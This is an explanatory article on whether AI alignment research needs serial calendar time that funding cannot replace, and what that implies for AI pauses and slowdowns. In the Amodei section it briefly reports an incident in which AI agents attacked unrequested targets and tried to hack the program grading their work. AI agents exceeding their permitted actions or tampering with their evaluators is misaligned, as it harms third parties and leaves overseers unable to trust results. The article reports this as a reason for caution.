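# The serial time argument: whether alignment research needs calendar time that money cannot replace

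## What the argument says and where it came from

The serial time argument is the claim that a larger budget or staff cannot speed up some research into the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), because each step depends on the result of the one before. If this is true, and the steps need more years than remain before dangerous AI exists, then delaying AI would give researchers extra time, which more funding could not provide.

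Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. The problem arises because engineers build a modern AI system by training a very large network of numbers until its outputs look right, rather than by writing its aims into it by hand. They usually cannot say why it makes a particular choice. A system that behaves well in tests may behave differently once it is more capable or meets a situation the tests left out. Capabilities research is work that makes AI systems more capable, whether or not it makes them safer. A single project can advance both alignment and capabilities, and much of the disagreement over serial time concerns such projects.

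The argument also depends on the difference between person-years and calendar time. A person-year is one person working for one year, so ten people produce ten person-years in a single calendar year. Some work is parallelizable, meaning that adding people shortens the calendar time it takes. Ten people can transcribe an archive in roughly a tenth of the time one person would need. But a medical trial that follows its patients for five years takes five years however many doctors work on it. If nobody can design a second five-year trial until the first has reported, the programme takes ten years. Its serial depth is then ten years. Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before, measured in years at ordinary human speed.

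### Yudkowsky's comparison

Later writers trace the idea to a blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked whether economic growth, which he had grown up regarding as an enormous good, might be bad news in one respect. He pictured a race between "Friendly AI" (FAI), whose goals stay good for people even as it rewrites and improves itself, and "unfriendly AI", a powerful AI built without solving the problem of keeping its goals good.

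He thought Friendly AI was mathematical work that depends on insight, while people building unfriendly AI could cobble together many pieces and would probably gain more from raw computing power. He thought the most likely reason for losing the race was the total serial depth of the research needed for a theory of stable self-improvement. A possible second reason was the problem of getting the right goals into the machine.

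Economic growth pays for more researchers and computers, both for AI development and for alignment. These speed up work that can be divided among many people more than work that depends on a chain of insights, so growth speeds up AI development more than alignment research. Yudkowsky wrote that he would prefer worlds in which the default timelines (estimates of when AI of a given level will exist) ran out in 2055 rather than 2035. He expected readers to object that growth also produces donors and geniuses for Friendly AI. He agreed, but replied that it produces them for the whole AI field, most of which he thought was working in the wrong direction. He did not recommend sabotaging the economy, which he expected to achieve very little and to carry risks of its own.

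Yudkowsky's argument requires only that unfriendly AI benefits more than Friendly AI from each additional worker. It doesn't depend on how many years Friendly AI takes, and it allows that extra money could help Friendly AI. A commenter under the post also concluded that growth is bad news, but without assuming that the work is serial. Suppose unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work and receives 10 a year, while Friendly AI takes 2,000 and receives 1. With no growth, the world has 100 years in which something might correct the imbalance. If both efforts grow by 5% a year, it has about 35. In this model, a sufficiently rich donor could correct the imbalance by hiring people for Friendly AI. If the work is deeply serial, the same money would help much less.

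How sure was he? The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected in the comments that the conclusion depended on five separate claims:

- The most important determinant of future welfare is whether people get Friendly or unfriendly AI.
- This will happen quite soon, and relevant work is already under way.
- The outcome depends mainly on having a theory that keeps an AI's goals stable.
- The main difficulty of that theory, compared with work on unfriendly AI, is its serial depth.
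- A 1% boost to the economy this year has a non-negligible effect on how parallel the relevant AI work is.

Christiano gave each of these claims at most an even chance of being true, and less than a 1% chance that all of them were. Yudkowsky replied that any event, even a moon landing, can be made to look improbable by splitting it into enough steps. He put the odds at 5:1 or 10:1 for the first claim and 10:1 or better for the last. He considered the second irrelevant because even 80 years would not have let him relax. He merged the claims about goal stability and serial depth into one, gave it odds between 2:1 and 4:1, and called it the main weak point. He did not combine these odds, but multiplying the corresponding probabilities gives somewhere between a half and two thirds.

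They are Yudkowsky's guesses in a comment thread. He again fell back on comparing the two cases, saying that whatever the weaknesses of the case that Friendly AI is the more serial of the two, the case for the reverse looked weaker to him. Christiano did not grant that more people in the field would make things worse. He pointed out that nobody worries that adding engineers to a dam project makes it more likely that someone will stumble on a way to build the dam before anyone understands it. He also argued that growth speeds up education, government and most other things people are trying to do, while wars and accidents speed up less. Neither of them had data on how either kind of research responds to extra people, so the comparison still rested on impressions. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, published a reply that June. In 2020 someone asked on the forum LessWrong, *Is AI safety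 research less parallelizable than AI research?* The answer cited Yudkowsky's post and a podcast interview in which Christiano again appeared to reject the claim.

### Soares's toy model

In 2022 Nate Soares, then the head of MIRI, restated the idea with numbers and without the economics. He was arguing against a defence he kept hearing from researchers, that their work advances capabilities but advances alignment more, so on balance it does good.

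Suppose, he wrote, that aligning an advanced AI requires 1,000 person-years of research. Nine hundred of them come in chunks of five years, and different people can work on different chunks at once, so 180 people could clear the lot in five years. Soares thought a more realistic crew was 1,800 people over ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time, which yields the same 900. The remaining 100 person-years make up four chunks of 25 years each, and nobody can finish any one of the four in less than 25 years. The four chunks can run side by side. (If they had to follow one another they would take a century, and the rest of the example would not work.)

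If dangerous AI is 26 years away, researchers who start on the long chunks today will finish with a year to spare. If a capabilities project then brings that date forward by two years, they will miss the deadline by a year. That holds even if the project also completes all 900 person-years of parallel work, because the long chunks still take 25 years. The project has used up two years of what Soares called serial time, the calendar time left before dangerous AI arrives.

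Soares made the point again in an invented dialogue. A conscientious capabilities researcher concedes that few calendar years may remain once a dangerous system is in sight, but expects far more research in those years, because the best minds and a great deal of money will by then be devoted to the problem. Soares replied that he doubted the world would respond so sensibly, and that even if it did, the added researchers and money would save people only if little of the work is serial. He expected a handful of years at best after the first rudimentary general AI.

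Soares offered a rule of thumb for telling parallelizable alignment work from serial work. The closer the work is to observing how existing systems behave, the more parallelizable it is, because many people can make observations at the same time. His clearest example was a future in which many researchers with good tools for seeing inside an artificial mind study what it is thinking. Work is more serial when it depends more on theory or on finding the right concepts for thinking about minds. He placed much of current alignment work somewhere in between. He drew on the history of science to explain why theory is hard to speed up by adding people, partly because the efforts of separate original thinkers often don't combine.

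Soares used the rule when judging research. He was noticeably more favourable to some theoretical projects that might also advance capabilities, partly because they offered serial alignment progress, which he considered scarce. But the rule is a judgement about fields rather than a measurement, and he said his real picture of the research was more complicated than the toy model.

### The finishing-time rule

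Soares gave numbers without a formula. A general rule lies behind them, and computer scientists use the same one to work out how far extra processors can speed up a program. Let W be the total work in person-years, N the number of people and D the serial depth in years. The finishing time T then satisfies

T ≥ max(D, W/N)

The work takes at least as long as the larger of D and W/N. It takes at least W/N years because N people supply at most N person-years in each calendar year, and at least D years because the longest chain takes that long however many people help. This is a minimum, and training, duplicated effort and mistakes all increase the actual time.

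With Soares's numbers, W is 1,000 and D is 25. The following headcounts are not his and are added for illustration. Ten people need at least 100 years. Forty people need exactly 25 years if four of them take the long chunks and the other 36 each do five of the short ones, one after another. Four thousand people still need 25 years, and all but 184 of them have nothing to do from the start.

Spending money on more researchers shortens the work only until the field reaches W divided by D, here 40 people. Going from ten researchers to twenty cuts the minimum from 100 years to 50, but hiring beyond 40 doesn't reduce it further. This also means that the trade Soares attacked is not always a bad one. Suppose the field has ten people and AI is 60 years off. They need 100 years, so they fail. If a capabilities project leaves them two fewer years but completes the 900 person-years of parallel work,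 only the four long chunks remain. Four of the ten can finish those in 25 years, with 33 to spare. If AI were 26 years off, the same project would leave 24 years, which is too few to finish the chunks.

The most careful recent statement of the rule comes from Trammell (2026), who heads economics at the research group Epoch AI. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* uses the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. However many engineers join the team, they can't finish in ten minutes, because they must identify, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. Two of Trammell's other points make Yudkowsky and Soares's argument harder to defend. He thinks a shortage of researchers and other inputs has usually held technology back more than the limits on dividing up the work, which puts most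 past research on the W/N side of the rule. He also finds serial depth in capabilities research, since training runs and experiments consist partly of computations that must wait for earlier ones. Yudkowsky's comparison therefore holds only if alignment research is more serial than capabilities research.

### What the conclusion requires

Similar claims have since spread well beyond MIRI. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that investing in the prevention of risks is no longer enough, and that companies must also slow the growth of capabilities so that prevention has time to keep up. He calls this pacing, which means slowing the development of more capable AI without halting it. A pause would be a halt, by one company, several or all. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) gives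 the basic case for restraint as "Safety progress takes time." But progress also takes time when a project is merely short of staff, and only serial depth rules out hiring more people as the solution.

MIRI itself no longer relies on seriality alone. In a briefing for policymakers, MIRI (2024) doubted that even a well-funded crash programme could correctly identify solutions that would not kill everyone, and called for a long delay. Its stated worry is about recognising a right answer, which is a different problem from reaching one in time. Yudkowsky and Soares treat calendar time as necessary but nowhere near sufficient. In *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?* (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability), on the If Anyone Builds It website that accompanies their book, they write that a hundred years with unlimited retries would probably be enough,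 but that three hundred years of theory without any chance to try and fail would very likely end in the wrong answer.

Serial depth supports a case for delay only if two premises are true. The first is that D is long compared with the time left. Even a two-year chain of work is too long if only eighteen months remain, whereas a 25-year chain could be finished easily within a century. People who favour slowing down disagree widely about how much time they need. Amodei believes that an extra year or two, spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, wants the risk to be very small and replies in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that this will take many years of slowdown, even allowing for the help that AI companies hope to get from AI.

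The second premise is that money cannot shorten D. Hiring raises N without changing D, but a budget can also buy tools that change the chain. In Trammell's factory, an accurate enough simulator of the production line would let engineers run tests in parallel that they would otherwise have to run one after another. Faster chips would shorten each experiment. Money may also buy automated alignment research, done largely by AI systems. These systems may have a higher serial speed than people, meaning they finish a chain of dependent steps faster. At ten times human speed, each of Soares's 25-year chunks would take two and a half years.

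## The case that alignment needs years in sequence

Soares made up the 25-year chunks in his 2022 toy model, but he believed real alignment research contains something like them. His reasons were that its leading researchers don't seem able to combine their efforts, and that some sciences have had to wait for a new generation to replace bad concepts.

### Researchers who don't stack

In a 2023 post, Soares wrote that alignment researchers don't seem to "stack". Researchers stack if quadrupling a highly skilled team lets it finish in about a quarter of the time. He was describing the few people with the vision and drive to lead their own research, and he said that each new one sets off in a new direction. He saw no synergy between Yudkowsky's research and Christiano's, and he thought that John Wentworth and the others he named had done little to speed up either of them. Sometimes a leader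 finds one or two people who see things the same way. Soares had tried several methods of getting potential leaders to pursue the same direction and had failed, though he allowed that others might succeed.

Soares's explanation was that the range of possible approaches is enormous, while few people have an intuition that could guide them. A newcomer who has one will probably pursue an approach nobody else is working on. Soares thought this was healthy and that many fields begin this way. But it means that recruiting adds new approaches without much reducing the time the existing ones take.

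Soares illustrated the point with another toy model, in which every leader's approach would eventually work, but only after 30 years of study. The first solution then arrives 30 years after the first leader began, however many others join. He called the model crappy and added that real paths differ in length, so each extra person brings the expected date forward at least a little.

How much depends on the spread of lengths. Suppose, with numbers that are not Soares's, that each path takes between 20 and 40 years, with every length equally likely, and that all the leaders start together. The fastest of n paths then takes an average of

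20 + 20/(n + 1) years

With one leader, the work takes 30 years on average. With four it takes 24, and with nineteen it takes 21. The first three additional leaders therefore save six years, the next fifteen save only three, and adding more can never bring the average below 20.

A commenter under the post assumed a different spread, in which a path that hasn't yet succeeded has the same chance of succeeding every year. If one path takes 30 years on average, the fastest of n then takes 30/n years, which is seven and a half for four leaders and about one and a half for nineteen, the same gain as if their efforts had added up perfectly. Another commenter noted that Soares's point survives if every approach needs some minimum time to pay off. That minimum, which nobody has measured for alignment, matters more here than the average. If paths ranged from 2 to 58 years, the average would still be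 30, but nineteen leaders would need less than five years.

Many paths may also lead nowhere. If each has a 10% chance of working, one leader has a 10% chance of success, while nineteen on different paths have about an 86% chance that at least one succeeds. Hiring more leaders is then well worth the money, but it mostly raises the chance of ever finding a solution. If the paths that work take at least 20 years, hiring can't produce a solution sooner.

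Soares's evidence was his impression of a handful of research programmes and his own attempts to merge some. His readers suggested causes that money might fix. One said that academics build on each other's work because they can't publish otherwise, whereas the online forums where much alignment research appears reward people for inventing their own version. Another said that a good researcher should expect to fail at first as a manager. Soares guessed that assistants and support staff could roughly double a leader's speed. In his toy model this would cut 30 years to 15, a bigger saving than eighteen extra leaders achieve in the 20-to-40-year example. Fifteen years would still be too long if, as he expected, only a handful of years remain after the first rudimentary general AI.

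The growth of the AI safety field is a poor test of his claim, because many of the new people work on other problems. In the forum post *PSA*, two safety researchers who don't work on alignment themselves write that little research is indisputably a direct attempt to align superintelligence. Slow progress could therefore mean either that the work has to be done largely in sequence or that few people have tried it.

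### Waiting for a new generation

Soares gave a second reason in his 2022 note, which was that technical fields often build up around subtly bad concepts. The next generation learns enough technique from these concepts to grasp the problem, and is young enough to find a new angle and replace them. He saw this pattern in analysis (the theory underlying calculus), metamathematics (the mathematical study of mathematics itself) and quantum physics. If alignment has to go through three such rounds, he argued, a field could hardly do it in five years, however large it became, and even 25 years seemed fast to him.

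The dates in quantum physics fit his account well. According to *One Hundred Years of Quantum Physics* (Kleppner and Jackiw, 2000), Max Planck proposed in 1900 that energy comes in discrete steps. Albert Einstein extended the idea to light in 1905, and Niels Bohr applied it to the atom in 1913. Bohr's theory accounted for the spectrum of hydrogen but was full of contradictions, and attempts to develop it kept failing. Then, between January 1925 and January 1928, a small group created quantum mechanics. Among them, Werner Heisenberg was 24 in 1925, Paul Dirac 23 and Wolfgang Pauli 25. Einstein, who had supplied some of the key ideas, rejected the new theory.

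But many young physicists developed quantum mechanics at the same time. The abstract of a history talk at the University of British Columbia describes the theory as a collective product and counts more than 200 publications worldwide within 18 months of Heisenberg's first paper on it, most of them by people under 30 without permanent posts. *The Role of Applications in the History of Quantum Mechanics* (Joas, 2025) likewise contrasts relativity, which centred on Einstein, with a quantum revolution that had several centres and many collaborators. Money helped too. Heisenberg and two other young Germans worked under Bohr in Copenhagen on Rockefeller Foundation fellowships, according to *Something rotten in the state of Denmark* (2023), a Physics Today review of a book on Bohr's network.

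The 25 years from Planck to Heisenberg are also only an upper limit on the time the work needed in sequence, because a larger field in peacetime might have done it sooner. Joas describes early quantum theory as the work of a handful of institutions, and the First World War fell in the middle of the period.

The history of calculus shows the same problem over a longer period. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz invented calculus in the late seventeenth century without a rigorous definition of a limit, the value that a changing quantity approaches. The historian Grabiner (1983) writes in *Who Gave You the Epsilon?* that it took 150 years to develop the proofs that modern students learn, which first appear in the work of Augustin-Louis Cauchy in the 1820s. For most of that time, though, few mathematicians cared about the lack of rigor. They were using calculus to solve problems about vibrating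 strings and planetary motion, and leading mathematicians treated its foundations as a matter for introductions and popular books.

Part of the delay was nevertheless serial. Cauchy needed a well-developed algebra of inequalities, which eighteenth-century mathematicians had built for an unrelated purpose, calculating the largest possible error in an approximation. One of them, Joseph-Louis Lagrange, also proved many of the results about derivatives (rates of change) that Cauchy later used. Lagrange based his proofs on the mistaken belief that nearly every function can be written as an infinite series of powers. Cauchy kept the proofs, simplified them and replaced the definition of the derivative they used. This closely matches the pattern Soares described.

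In 1784 Lagrange and his colleagues at the Berlin Academy tried to buy an answer by offering a prize for work on the foundations of calculus. No entry satisfied Lagrange, although two grew into books, and Cauchy's first textbook on the subject appeared 37 years after the prize was offered. One prize is a weak test of what a large, steady budget could do. Grabiner gives more credit to mathematicians' move from jobs at royal courts to teaching posts, because teaching forced them to think about basic concepts.

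Older scientists do not always hold a field back, either. David Hull and colleagues found in 1978 that age was only a minor factor in who accepted evolution after Darwin published, and Peter Messeri found in 1988 that older geologists adopted plate tectonics sooner than younger ones. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) provides evidence on the other side. It examines what happened after eminent life scientists died early. Their collaborators published less in the field, while outsiders published markedly more, and the outsiders' papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. The economists found that outsiders seem reluctant to challenge a field's leader while the leader is alive. A funder could partly overcome that reluctance by paying newcomers to try rival approaches. Azoulay also told MIT News that the study concerns everyday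 science, whereas Planck, whose longer remark is the source of the line about funerals, was writing about the birth of quantum physics.

### Theory and engineering

Soares's historical examples all come from theoretical work. A commenter on his 2022 note objected that few human activities are as serial as mathematics and theory, and that engineering is much easier to divide among people, as shown by how much it speeds up in wartime. If alignment is more like designing aircraft than discovering quantum mechanics, a determined government could speed it up.

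Another commenter answered that the choice of examples was no coincidence. Nobody knows what aligning an advanced AI would involve even in principle, the commenter argued, so alignment is very far from a well-specified engineering problem. Once someone invents a framework for doing it, an enormous number of engineers could build and improve it in parallel. The commenter thus concedes that the engineering can be done in parallel. The remaining dispute is over whether alignment must go through a theoretical stage first, and how long that stage would last.

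Soares thinks alignment research must work out how AI systems work, and that capabilities research can skip this. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, he argues that the fastest route to more powerful AI will probably continue to be one that reveals little about how the systems work. Without some "science of artificial minds", he considers the prospects for aligning AI smarter than humans quite dim. If he is right on both counts, alignment requires a long sequence of work that capabilities research doesn't, and Yudkowsky's comparison depends on that difference.

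Others doubt that alignment needs such a science. One commenter suggested that a non-rigorous craft might be good enough for AI up to a certain level, and that those systems could then help extend the craft to the next level. Eighteenth-century calculus gives this view some support, since Grabiner points out that mathematicians were usually right despite their poor foundations. But they could often check their answers, and a wrong one did little harm. If a craft fails on an AI powerful enough to disempower people, nobody may be able to correct the mistake.

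One reader of the 2023 post wrote that if alignment really needs decades of new concepts, we are probably doomed, so he would bet on Soares being wrong and work with existing methods. That is a sensible bet for a researcher who can't move the deadline, but governments may be able to move it.

### How long a halt would have to be

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training any AI with more than 10^24 computing operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took. Inspectors would monitor large groups of AI chips, and the coalition would also restrict research that brings superintelligence closer.

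Scher and colleagues say that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially compared with the present race, but might not be enough. They give two main reasons to prepare for a longer one. The first is that alignment is probably a difficult technical problem, and it is hard to be confident that a proposed solution works. The second is that they expect world leaders to want at least several years to deal with other problems, such as mass unemployment and the concentration of power. When MIRI announced the proposal, it said the halt could last decades. The claim is that the world should be ready for a halt that long, though leaders could end it earlier if they came to think a shorter one was acceptable.

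None of these reasons is about serial depth, but one of the conditions Scher and colleagues suggest for lifting the halt is inherently serial. They suggest waiting for a strong alignment field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems. A bigger budget might add successes to that record, but it can't produce a five-year record in two years.

Longer halts also need stricter rules. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after two years developers could stay within the training cap and still build AI that would take nine times that much computation today. After ten years the factor would be about 59,000. The proposal therefore restricts research as well as chips, though Scher and colleagues say restricting research is normally a bad idea.

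What would a halt of a given length achieve? Let D be the serial depth of the work that remains, L the years left without a halt and P the length of the halt. If enough people are available, so that only the longest chain matters, the halt makes the difference between failure and success when

L < D ≤ L + P

The value of the halt is therefore the chance that D falls inside the added time. Suppose 2 years are left and the remaining work needs 2 to 42 years, with every length equally likely. Each year of halt then covers one fortieth of the range and adds 2.5 percentage points to the chance of finishing. The last column shows the results if the work needs 2 to 7 years instead.

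| Length of halt | Added chance if D is 2 to 42 years | Added chance if D is 2 to 7 years |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.25 points | 10 points |
| 2 years | 5 points | 40 points |
| 5 years | 12.5 points | 100 points |
| 20 years | 50 points | 100 points |

The two shortest halts match the proposal's estimates for partial measures. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pact between the two countries that nobody enforced elsewhere might gain a couple of years. If D probably runs to decades, such measures help little and the argument favours a long halt. If D is a few years, a short halt provides much of the time needed, and the second decade of a long one adds nothing. Anyone who favours a short pause because alignment is deeply serial therefore needs a reason to think the work is nearly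 finished. Soares's 2022 example assumed that it was, since his researchers were only one year short.

Long halts can also break down. Scher and colleagues warn that countries outside the agreement and secret state projects inside it could threaten a halt. If a planned 20-year halt had a 5% chance of collapsing at the start of each year, it would last about 12 years on average. In the 2-to-42-year case, it would add about 30 points instead of 50.

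The calculation also counts each year of the halt as a full year of progress. If researchers advanced half as fast without newer models to study, an unbroken 20-year halt would add 25 points.

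## The objection that time is worth little without capable models to study

Some opponents of a pause would say that half speed is too optimistic. They think alignment research consists mainly of experiments on AI systems, so the value of a year depends on which systems exist during it. Researchers may learn little in a decade with weak models, then answer previously untestable questions within a few months of getting a very capable one.

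### The years before GPT-3

The AI researcher Nora Belrose made this case in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023). She noted that nobody gets a complex system exactly right at the first attempt, so engineers build something, watch how it fails and correct it. She argued that a pause would force alignment researchers to test their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time. She thought people could already align GPT-4 pretty well, so researchers would soon run short of failures to learn from.

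As evidence, Belrose cited the years before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, when the field had nothing like a general intelligence to test. Researchers wrote theory, argued about philosophy on LessWrong and occasionally ran toy experiments in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it. Belrose thought this work had achieved little. MIRI, which led the theoretical work, later said that its efforts had failed. She argued that some of the theory may even have done harm by spreading misleading ideas, such as the expectation that an AI would rigidly maximize a fixed goal.

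Language models then brought rapid progress. Her examples included reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards the answers people prefer when they compare several. She expected a pause to bring back the earlier conditions, with plausible but false speculation becoming orthodoxy because no experiment could refute it.

The difference in progress before and after 2020 is weaker evidence than it looks, because far fewer people worked on alignment in the earlier period. Comparing the two periods therefore mixes the effect of better models with the effect of more staff and money. Human feedback also only partly supports Belrose's argument. Christiano, Amodei and colleagues published an influential version of the method in 2017, three years before GPT-3, after testing it on Atari games and simulated robots. Capable language models were needed to show how useful the method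 was, as Belrose would expect, but it would have arrived later if its inventors had waited for those models before starting.

Soares could also accept most of her list of failures. He thinks a field often has to discard bad concepts before it finds good ones, which would explain a decade of unsuccessful theory as well as her account does. The failures show that theory is slow without capable models, but not that experiments can replace it.

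A commenter under Belrose's essay objected that if alignment research needs larger models, any slowdown is bad, even an effective one. Belrose also opposes even a successful global pause, partly because she thinks the institutions needed to enforce it could lead to permanent tyranny. She argues that a badly designed pause would leave researchers worse off when it ended. If only software research stopped, and chips kept doubling in performance per dollar every two and a half years, developers would have chips with 16 times the performance per dollar after ten years and 256 times after twenty. When the pause ended, capabilities could jump so far at once that nobody could study the stages in between.

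That fear of a jump makes her position more favourable to slowing down than it first appears. Belrose wants each new system to be only modestly more capable than the last, so that people can use well-tested systems to help align the next. This also has to happen in sequence, because researchers must study one generation before they can apply the lessons to its successor. If each round takes some months, developers who release new generations faster than that don't leave enough time for the process she relies on. Her argument is therefore a strong objection to a long halt at one level of capability, but a much weaker objection to slower progress.

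### What a year contains

Christiano raised a doubt about people rather than models with Yudkowsky, and apparently again on the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. If safety work is no harder to divide among many people than other AI work, a shortage of researchers may be holding alignment back more than a shortage of years. Belrose could be right about models even if Christiano is wrong about dividing the work, because experiments can also depend on one another's results.

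A commenter on MIRI's draft agreement argued that serial time isn't the only input that matters. Alignment also benefits from computing power, money, talent and smarter AI systems, which can serve as research assistants and as subjects for experiments. The commenter accepted that the world might need to halt for decades but thought banning AI research would badly slow alignment, and wanted researchers to work with models that are as capable as possible while posing minimal risk. The commenter also asked how much MIRI values an extra year by itself, compared with an extra year with smart AI systems to experiment on.

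One reply was that the choice may never arise, because reaching any international deal would take at least a year, and perhaps three even to begin, by which time AI would already have reached the limit of what was safe to build. Another was that a body overseeing the halt could grant computing power to safety researchers who showed they needed it. Both replies assume that a halt would leave researchers with useful models, and a halt in 2023 would have left them with GPT-4.

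### Slowing down late

Amodei thinks proposals to slow AI made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. He writes that trying to solve their alignment problems felt like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes current models offer almost endless insight into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. One reason he now wants to slow down is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work.

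In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still rejects a full halt as infeasible and undesirable. He believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits and that people can build it safely. One of his proposals is a waiting period, initially of 60 to 90 days, during which a company may not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. This largely avoids Belrose's objection, since the new model already exists and alignment researchers can study it. To let more people study new models, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel proposes in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026) that a company must release a model to the public for at least 90 days before using it to build a successor.

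The serial time argument doesn't determine when a slowdown should happen. If research that must be done in sequence advances at the same speed regardless of which models are available, a two-year halt adds two years of progress whether it starts today or just before AI becomes dangerous. If better models speed up the research, a later halt adds more progress, provided that the halt happens.

The blogger Scott Alexander builds a strategy on that last possibility in *Against SURA* (2026). SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", the view that a company worried about AI should stop building it whatever its rivals do. Alexander's first choice is a global pause, hopefully lasting decades, which he calls Plan A. If that doesn't happen, under Plan C the leading companies, if they take alignment seriously, would pause together for as long as their lead over less careful rivals lasts.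 They would use that time to work on alignment and release a superintelligence, which they hope is aligned, at the last possible moment. Alexander wants them to wait until then so that they can work with AI that is almost superintelligent. He calls the plan dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one for that situation.

To see what Plan C gives up, suppose that dangerous AI is three years away. The careful companies race ahead and reach the brink in two years, but their rivals copy their methods, spend more to keep up and arrive six months later. If alignment research goes k times as fast at the brink as it does today, the plan yields

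2 + 0.5k years of progress at today's speed

Without the race there would be three years, so if we ignore any improvement in models before the brink, the plan gains time only if k is greater than 2. If the lead is one month, k has to exceed 12. If the remaining work is a chain of ideas that better models can't speed up, k is 1 and the race loses half a year. The race would lose nothing if the rivals were going to arrive after two and a half years anyway, so the result depends heavily on how much the leaders speed up everyone else.

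Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, disagrees with most of Alexander's essay. But in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), he concedes that a global pause probably won't happen, so many of the futures that go well will involve Plan C. He calls this Alexander's strongest point. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, objects to the racing. He argues in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Plan C is effectively the same as the cruder view that the good side must build powerful AI first. If every company that considers itself careful reasons this way, they will all accelerate.

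### When waiting pays

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, puts similar assumptions into a mathematical model. It counts only the interests of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would raise average life expectancy as long as the chance of AI killing everyone was below 97%.

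But research may reduce that chance, so waiting can be better than launching at once. Waiting also has a cost, because people die in the meantime. A stripped-down version of Bostrom's model gives a rule for when to stop. Let P be the current risk of catastrophe and r the rate at which research reduces it, as a proportion of P per year. Let m₀ be today's yearly death rate, 1/40, and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. Waiting pays as long as

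P > (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

When research makes no progress, r is zero and the right-hand side is 97%, as before. The table applies the rule to a starting risk of 50%. Its figures are calculated from the formula and are not Bostrom's own.

| Time for research to halve the risk | Risk at which to launch | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 50% | none |
| 10 years | 26% | 9.6 years |
| 1 year | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
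| 3 months | 0.9% | 1.5 years |

Bostrom finds the same pattern, with the longest delays justified when safety progress is moderately slow. If progress is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime. Very fast progress soon makes the risk small, so a long delay is unnecessary.

He then lets the rate of progress change over time. He assumes moderate progress before anyone can build artificial general intelligence (AGI), when researchers can study only its precursors. Once an AGI exists but its makers have not yet deployed it, he assumes very rapid progress for weeks to months, then about a year of slower but still fast progress. Progress then returns to roughly the pre-AGI rate for several years. After that it becomes very slow and consists of fundamental research or the search for new kinds of AI.

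Under these assumptions, the best policy is often to pause for some months or a few years once AGI is possible. In some cases it is also best to reach that point faster, so that the productive period starts sooner. Bostrom warns that a pause that comes too early may use up support for a later one if people conclude that it was pointless.

Bostrom assumes the burst of progress in his model, so the model isn't evidence that capable systems make alignment research faster. His choice to count only living people also matters. He notes that his earlier work found that even very long delays could be worthwhile for someone who also cares about future generations and wants to reduce the risk of extinction.

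The model also assumes that risk falls smoothly, but a serial chain may give most of its benefit at the end. If the risk stays at 50% until researchers finish a 25-year chain, then drops to zero, and death rates are the same as before, launching now gives people alive today an average of 700 more years of life. Waiting 25 years gives them about 768. Launching after 24 years gives them only about 402, which is worse than not waiting at all, because many of them have died by then and the risk is still 50%.

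### How much time the brink leaves

Soares warns that few calendar years will remain once dangerous AI is in sight. His warning applies to Alexander's plan too, because the plan's timetable depends on how far behind the rivals are. Alexander mentions leads of six months and two months. An author writing as CA23 estimates in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026) that Anthropic is unlikely to end up with even a two-month lead. In a reply that Ben Pace quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), Alexander also accepts that the careful companies might fail to agree on a pause.

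The proposed slowdowns are also short. Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's modelling, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Those figures generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Anthropic has so far committed, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after each model that advances the frontier. If continued throughout, that wait would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), calls the offer inadequate. Amodei's case rests on what researchers could do with an extra year or two, but on these estimates his waiting period would provide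 less than half a year.

Lifland wants a slowdown of many years, far longer than the United States' lead over China, so he thinks an international agreement will probably be necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China were determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing. In July the same group proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

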